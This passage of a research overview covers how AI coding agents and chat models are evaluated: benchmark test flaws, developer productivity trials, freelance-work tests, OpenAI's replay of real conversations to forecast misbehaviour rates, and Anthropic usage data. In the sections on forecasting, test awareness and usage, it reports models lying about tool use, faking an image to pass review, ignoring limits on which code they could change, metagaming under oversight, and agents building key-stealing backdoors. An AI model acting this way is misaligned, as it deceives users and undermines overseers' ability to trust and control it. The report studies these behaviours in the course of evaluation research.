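An earlier and much smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), turned out worse for the agent. An agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to use. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and at the later study's acceptance rate of 39%, reviewers would reject all four by chance about one time in seven. All four also lacked adequate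 tests of their own, a fault that maintainers in the later study were told to overlook. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four usable, about a third of the time that the original work took, which suggests that a rejected patch can still be useful.

### Tests that reject correct code

Automatic graders also reject correct solutions. The tests in SWE-bench come from the human programmer's fix, and they sometimes require details that the task never mentions. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a user wants diagrams to show type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the human programmer chose and that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the description covers one fault, but the tests also check that two others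 are fixed, because the human programmer fixed all three together.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks from the benchmark, each checked by at least six engineers. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for functions missing from the task description in 18.8%. A further 5.1% had other faults.

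METR's data seem to contradict this. Besides the patches that had passed the tests, its maintainers reviewed 31 that had failed, covering 27 tasks. They judged a failed patch valid in only one task (3.7%).

The two figures differ largely because of how each team chose its sample. OpenAI audited tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A task with an impossible test would almost certainly fall into this group, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362 tasks. If all of these were sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be faulty. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, but the page also mentions an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of the tasks had errors.

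METR did not select its 31 failed patches at random; they came from a pilot and a later check. One case in 27 tasks gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 19% for the rate. The maintainers judged only whether they would accept a particular patch, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task was fair. An agent can fail an unfair test with code that is wrong anyway, so wrongly rejected patches will be rarer than faulty tasks.

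The share of failures caused by faulty tests also grows as agents improve. A weak agent that fails 300 of the 500 tasks probably fails most of them through its own mistakes. When OpenAI published its audit, the best agent scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95 tasks, and at least 82 of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. METR's low rate and OpenAI's high one can therefore both be right for the patches and tasks each group examined.

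Errors of this kind would shrink METR's 24-point gap but probably not close it. If maintainers would accept 3.7% of the patches that failed the tests, the gap would be about 22 points, and if they would accept 19%, it would be about 12. The gap would disappear only if they accepted about 39% of the failed patches, the same rate as for patches that passed, and test results would then not help predict whether maintainers would accept a patch.

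OpenAI also found that scores were too high because models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. All the leading models it tested could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or human fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning correctly placed this setting in version 4.1 of the software. The benchmark therefore over-represents problems whose solutions the model has already seen, and this knowledge will not help it fix a bug in a firm's private code.

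OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and judged 200 to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. This figure refers to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. It could be too low because people reviewed only the flagged tasks.

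Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, weak tests were the fault that engineers chose most often. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Adding the share of broken tasks to a model's score therefore wouldn't correct it. OpenAI has a stake in these benchmarks because it competes on them, although it published examples that anyone can check.

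### Trials with experienced developers

Acceptance by a maintainer shows whether a patch is usable, but not whether the agent saved anybody time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured this with 16 developers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial counted all the time spent on a task, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

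Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown might have been slight, but the trial rules out anything close to the predicted savings.

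Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code very well, and the projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

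The trial covers all three parts of the gap. The tasks came from the developers' own work lists, a person familiar with the project guided the AI, and the work had to satisfy the project's reviewers. The trial didn't test these influences separately, so the slowdown can't be attributed to any one of them.

The slowdown also doesn't contradict the benchmark scores of the time, when the best models solved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand, trying an agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and a failed attempt leaves nothing useful. If the agent succeeds half the time, the average is 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 minutes. If only half of the patches that pass the tests are good enough for the project, the success rate is 25% and the average is 105 minutes. An agent that would save time if passing the tests were enough can therefore lose time when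 its patches must also meet the project's standards. METR also notes that its study of maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported results for more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

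METR itself considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to take part. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

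A trial with real developers and real tasks can also have the wrong task mix. If developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up, the trial makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 25% overall, but if the developer withholds half of the tasks that it speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 17%. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but it can't tell by how much.

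### Two tests of paid work

Outside programming, two tests of professional work have given very different results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. Each agent received the original brief and files, and three evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeded if most evaluators thought a reasonable client would accept its work and that it met the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

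GDPval, from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks that professionals devised for 44 occupations. Experts compare the agent's work with a human professional's and choose the one they prefer, or declare a tie. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two tests in February 2026:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Mostly real freelance projects | Experts' inventions |
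| Usual output | Designs, 3D models, video, audio | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Success | A reasonable client would accept it | Experts prefer it or call it a tie |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

The difference remains when the model is the same. GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval tasks but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects.

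Project length does not seem to explain the difference, even though the freelance projects took people about four times as long. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the Remote Labor Index, reports that agents' success rates on the index stay flat or rise slightly as the time a person needs increases. Agents can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

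The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval mostly tests research and writing, which are among language models' strengths, while the Remote Labor Index tests work that an agent can check only by looking at it or listening to it. Agents also lacked suitable tools at first. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop does not run on the Linux computers the agents used, and that the first tests limited agents to one hour per project.

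The index and GDPval also have different rules for acceptance. In the index, a single serious defect can be enough for a project to be rejected. Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A GDPval expert compares the agent's document with a human's, and may prefer the agent's even if neither is good enough to send to a client, or the human's even if both are acceptable. Nobody has scored the same work under both rules, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results they explain.

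Both tests supply all the information the agent needs, so missing context can't explain why the index is harder. This is also a reason to think that both overstate how well agents would do in an office job, where a worker has to find the relevant files among many others and ask what the client wants. Brand and Burnham consider the setup more realistic for freelance projects, which have less background. In APEX-Agents, a third benchmark, the relevant documents sit among unrelated files, and the best score was 30%. But its developers also revised the tasks to be harder for models, so the lower score can't be attributed to the unrelated files.

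The contrast between the index and GDPval is therefore mainly evidence about the effect of task mix, though the two also differ in tools and success criteria. Neither score measures the share of paid work that agents can do. Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance platform, and included projects from 23. They left out back-end web programming, which agents may do well, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a browser. They also left out tutoring, project management and other work with clients or teams, much of which would probably be hard for agents.

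The index's evaluators were also not the clients who had commissioned the projects. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each verdict, and a client who used the files for months might find faults that they missed. But the index has no baseline like METR's 68%. A second competent freelancer might also fail to match the first on some projects, in which case 100% would be too high a standard for agents.

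By July 2026, the best score on the index had risen to 15.8%, achieved by the model Fable 5. Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 third with 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project out of 240. Part of the increase since the launch may come from better harnesses, which now gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts before submission. Even so, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same setup, although it also had three times the budget per project.

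The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match the human verdicts on four earlier models, whose combined success rate was 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge's success rates were two to three times too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, which only someone who opened the 3D model would notice. The judge still ranked the models almost as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. An evaluator could therefore use it to compare models, but adjusting it on the older models did not make its success rates accurate for the newer ones.

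## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

OpenAI has come closest to testing directly whether representative samples predict deployment better than ordinary tests do. Its method, Deployment Simulation, gives a new model the conversations that users had with an older one and measures how often the new model misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the method's forecasts with the rates in real use and with forecasts from hard test prompts. Most of the evidence concerns single ChatGPT replies, so it applies only partly to agents.

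### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how often GPT-5.4 will write hateful content, while people are still using GPT-5.2. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including GPT-5.2's reply.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write a new reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
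4. Have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, check every reply against a fixed description of each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, check real GPT-5.4 conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The forecast for hateful content was 25.1 replies per 100,000, and the real rate was 39.0. Williams and colleagues measure the error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, which gives 39.0/25.1 = 1.55. A forecast of 60.6 would have been too high by the same factor. A ratio suits rare events because a miss of 14 per 100,000 is minor when the real rate is 300 but serious when it is 5.

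The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool. The sample leaves out users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file.

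### Comparison with hard prompts

OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content consist of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. An evaluator can use either these prompts or a simulation to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods on 27 changes, one for each of nine categories in each of three releases.

In 13 of the 27 changes, the real rate moved at least 1.5-fold. Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so for seven (54%). Across all 27, simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. GPT-5.4 was the only release for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and each method was right for seven of its nine categories.

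The difference between 12 and seven comes from three changes in extremist content and two in help with violent crime. Every model passed all the hard prompts on extremism, so these tests showed no change even though the real rates changed. A set of hard prompts stops being informative once every model passes it, while a representative sample remains informative as long as it contains enough failures to count.

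To turn hard-prompt scores into rates, the team fitted a line for each category to the scores and real rates of the three earlier models, on logarithmic scales. Simulation came closer than these hard-prompt forecasts to GPT-5.4's real rate in six of the nine categories. The difference was especially large for help with non-violent crime, where the real rate was 11.4 per 100,000. Simulation gave 12.0, but the hard-prompt forecast was only 0.7 because GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts. Each line was fitted to only three points, so a better conversion might make the hard prompts more competitive with simulation.

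### Comparison with the previous model's rate

Forecasting that failure rates won't change takes much less compute than simulation. The table compares the two forecasts for five of the 20 categories, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of forecast | Error of old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
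| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it tripled.

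Simulation beat the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, gives a median error of 1.5 for all its forecasts. The old rates do about as well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a median error of 1.47 for simulation and 1.53 for the old rates. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with real rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the old rates.

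OpenAI argues that the categories with large changes matter most for a release decision. In eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation forecast the new rate more accurately than the old rate did. But this comparison favours simulation, because the old rate's error is the size of the change, so selecting the categories that changed most selects those where the old rate did worst. An evaluator also can't know before release which categories these will be, only where simulation forecasts a large change. Simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold from the old rate in eight categories, and was more accurate than the old rate in only four of them.

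Part of the forecast error comes from a bias in the simulation that an evaluator can correct. Simulated rates of harassment were too low for both models, at 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, but the simulations showed almost no change between the models, which is close to the real result. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1. Applying the same proportional rise to GPT-5.2's real rate of 17.8 gives a forecast of 31.2 for GPT-5.4, which lowers the error from 1.55 to 1.25. Across the nine content categories with the necessary figures, this correction lowers the median error from about 1.5 to 1.25. However, the calculation was made after the outcomes were known, so the correction needs a test on a new release.

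OpenAI has since started comparing simulations with each other. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, an increase from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

### Which forecasts came before the release

The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, so readers can see how the results changed. It planned two statistical tests, one comparing simulation with the old rates and the other comparing it with the hard prompts. Both score a forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures that occurred. The table gives p-values, the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if simulation were no better.

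| Forecasts | Against old rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered on 20 April, after changes to the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections to both baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The pre-release forecasts passed neither test at the usual threshold of 0.05. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts one day before any team member looked at the outcomes. These clearly beat the hard prompts. The team later found mistakes in both baselines, and correcting them made simulation look worse. Williams and colleagues say the final value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

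The paper therefore gives some evidence that representative conversations predict failure rates better than hard prompts do, but no evidence that they predict them better than the old rate does overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the figures of 92% and 54% but omits the comparison with the old rates.

### Why forecasts miss, and how users react

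A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed. To separate the two causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. If the failure rates in that replay differ from GPT-5.4's real rates, the replay itself must be the cause. Changes in users' conversations must explain any difference between that replay and the one in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment.

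The largest errors, including the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, came mostly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. This suggests a more realistic replay, but it isn't a forecast, because the model and the conversations are already known.

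The limit of 2.5 applies to one step between two similar models in the same product. Old logs contain none of the new work that people give a more capable model. If GPT-5.2 couldn't file a tax return, for example, few of its users would have asked it to, so replaying their conversations would tell us little about how its successor handles them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness when a model gains substantially new abilities or tools.

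In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes in OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of this variation. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more situations, but now thinks the most recent ones might have been better.

### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A service that sends 100 million replies a day could have nearly 500 such failures in that time. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. By the rule of three, a million replays with no failures would only rule out rates above three in a million.

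Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, with extra replays of conversations that are likely to go wrong. This would find rare failures with fewer replays overall, but only if some old conversation can trigger them. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests for rare and severe risks.

The automated audit has a similar limit. Its one success is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 and which the team concluded afterwards the audit would have found before that release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and a single example gives little idea of how many other new behaviours the audit would miss. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team claims that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

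### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, since the prompts contain what real people wrote. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- **Detection:** a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the whole exchange and judged whether it came from a test.
- **Stated awareness:** a monitoring model searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
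- **Metagaming:** another monitor looked for any reasoning about how someone would oversee or score the model's behaviour.

| Source of the exchange | Detection | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
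| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The detector labeled simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from users who were trying out the model or asking for homework help. Traditional tests were often easy to identify from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

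A model may behave the same way in a test even when the detection rate is high. The detector answered a direct question about each exchange, while the model doing the task may never have considered whether it was in a test. AIME has a detection rate of nearly 100% but little metagaming, and a model that recognises a maths exam still has to solve the problems. In the tests for scheming and for exploiting scoring, by contrast, the monitor rated metagaming's effect on the model's decisions as substantial. The scheming average depends heavily on one test about sabotaging safety research, which supplied more than half of the runs and had metagaming in 96% of them, while three of the other scheming tests had none.

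The experiment also left out a possible clue that the model is being tested. GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had started, but in a real forecast the new model continues an older model's conversation and might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. In addition, neither monitor can detect awareness that a model doesn't put into its written reasoning.

Evaluators without real conversations can try to make invented ones more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, to re-create tasks from real deployment transcripts. Repeated critique made the re-creations more realistic than Petri's usual output, but in some settings a judge still rarely found them more realistic than the real transcripts.

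### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original session. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could also cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses.

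They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. The model simulating the tools had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. It could run many commands on the copy of the code and return the real results.

The team tested realism by showing a judge model a real and a simulated ending of the same session and asking it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean that it could not tell the endings apart. However, GPT-5.4 both judged the endings and simulated the tools, and the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this judge, though it also strengthened the judge. A convincing response can also be wrong, for example if the simulator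 reports that a file has been deleted when the real system would have refused. The agent's next steps will then look realistic but differ from those it would have taken in the real system.

The rates of misbehaviour are better evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in real use. This is easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour, because the same model tends to take similar steps, and the original session already contains the right tool responses for them. That record helps less when a new model takes different steps. Williams and colleagues also forecast rates for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but they don't report the real rates that followed.

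OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories in that replay, mostly in minor ways. It sometimes ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Serious misbehaviour, the second-highest severity level, occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and nothing reached the highest level. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because outside customers give agents different work.

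Each replay also covers only the agent's work after the user's last message, which may include many tool calls. The old model did everything before that. If the new agent tends to misread a project in the first hour and build on the mistake for the rest of the day, a replay that starts from the old agent's sound work won't show this. In preliminary experiments, the team found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates. But the forecasts it checked against a later release were all for ChatGPT, where conversations usually depend much less on earlier actions.

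Companies can also use simulation without trying to forecast failure rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated conversations before customers meet them. When an agent calls a tool that would change an account, it gets an invented response in the correct format. The tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. Nubank uses the simulations to decide which versions to develop further, and results with real customers to decide what to deploy.

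### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a developer's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat, a collection of a million such conversations, by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

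The forecasts are less accurate for misbehaviour relevant to agents than the average suggests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with five models, found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The WildChat data dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, with some consisting of a single greeting.

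Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which can show whether a false statement was deliberate. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned behaviour but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, which uses invented scenarios to try to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these eleven models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97, even though the WildChat ranking was based on everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that models prone to everyday failures may also be prone to serious ones, or that Petri's scores may themselves mostly reflect everyday failures. They also acknowledge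 that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

### Who can check the forecasts

OpenAI invented Deployment Simulation, owns the conversations, chose the categories and supplied the grader. It has disclosed evidence against the method, including the failed tests and a copying error that had favoured simulation, but nobody outside the company can check its failure counts. OpenAI also uses the same grader to calculate both the forecast and the rate after release, so if the grader misses a kind of deception both times, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are wrong.

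Changes in measurement can also make it impossible to check a forecast. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference between the two models in this category. Most of the apparent fall therefore seems to come from changes in measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that these changes prevented it from validating the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, and says it will make such checks a priority in future.

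No independent group appears to have replicated the main results since June. Outside researchers can make forecasts from WildChat, but they need the developer's real rates to check them. WildChat is also most likely to work for OpenAI's models, since its conversations came from ChatGPT users. Other developers could compare WildChat forecasts with their own logs and publish the errors without releasing any private conversations, as Williams and colleagues have urged them to do.

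## Usage records and surveys of deployed agents

Developers rarely release their users' sessions, but some have published statistics about them. Researchers have also surveyed teams that build agents for firms. These sources show what people use agents for, how closely they supervise them and how often the agents succeed. Each covers only part of deployment, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

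### Which fields use agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from late 2025 and early 2026. It covers sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it can only analyse its customers' tool calls one by one.

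Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each made up a few percent at most. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks concentrate on programming. Those benchmarks are therefore much closer to this record of use than to the US labour market.

However, counting tool calls gives more weight to tasks that take more calls. Suppose a coding task takes 40 calls and a customer's question takes four. If agents handle ten questions for every coding task, coding accounts for half of the calls but only one in 11 tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work with many steps.

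Agents appear in a wider range of fields when systems are counted instead of actions. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. The 69 systems with a stated field covered 26 fields, led by technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%). Respondents could name several fields, so the shares add up to more than 100%. This count gives a bank's document checker the same weight as a coding agent that runs all day. An evaluator needs a count like this to learn how agents perform at a typical firm, but needs tool-call data to learn what share of all agent actions go wrong.

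The mix of tasks also differs between providers. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which productivity and learning tasks dominated use of Perplexity, another company's AI product.

Some of the recorded use isn't deployment. In the group of tool calls with the highest average risk score in Anthropic's sample, agents were building hidden ways to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many such calls came from security evaluations, but it can't reliably separate tests from real use. A benchmark built to match these records would therefore partly reproduce existing tests.

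### How long agents work and who supervises them

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Long unattended runs were therefore a very small part of use.

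Anthropic contrasts these figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, and concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, though it warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. The five hours are how long a person would need, while a turn's length is how long the agent runs, so an agent that finished a person's five-hour job in 40 minutes would fit both figures.

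Its other evidence is somewhat better. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users' habits and product changes also mattered. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agents evidently needed less help, but this doesn't show that they could have managed without the help they still received.

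Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each action, though they may also be giving the agent harder work.

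Across customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude labelled the calls and sometimes recorded a person as involved when none was. At least a quarter of all calls, and a third of those on complex tasks, happened without a person. Benchmarks that give the agent no help represent this part of deployment, but they omit the supervision present in much of the rest.

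Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher, because a task can involve many calls. If these actions were spread evenly, a task with 50 calls would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.992⁵⁰) of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain agents, such as those that write to customers, so the true share of tasks could be much lower than that. The 0.8% figure also doesn't measure how often agents cause harm, since most emails to customers do no damage and a wrong number in a spreadsheet can do a lot if nobody corrects it in time.

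### Success on tasks that people choose

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude in conversations and in customers' own software. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the January 2026 edition analysed one million conversations and one million transcripts from customers' software, all from November 2025. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. After accounting for failures, the company cut its forecasts of productivity gains roughly in half.

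Success also falls with task length on benchmarks, and Anthropic presents its analysis as a complement to METR's time horizons. The agreement is good evidence that longer tasks are harder for models in use, and that benchmark makers didn't create the pattern by their choice of tasks. The rates of decline may still differ, because users choose which tasks to give a model, while benchmark makers give it every task in the set.

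An agent can succeed more often in deployment than on a benchmark without being any more capable. For example, an agent that completes 90% of routine tasks and 30% of unusual ones would score 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. Users who have learned what it can do might give it four routine tasks for every unusual one, which would raise its success rate to 78%. If their corrections also rescued half of the failed attempts, the rate would reach 89%.

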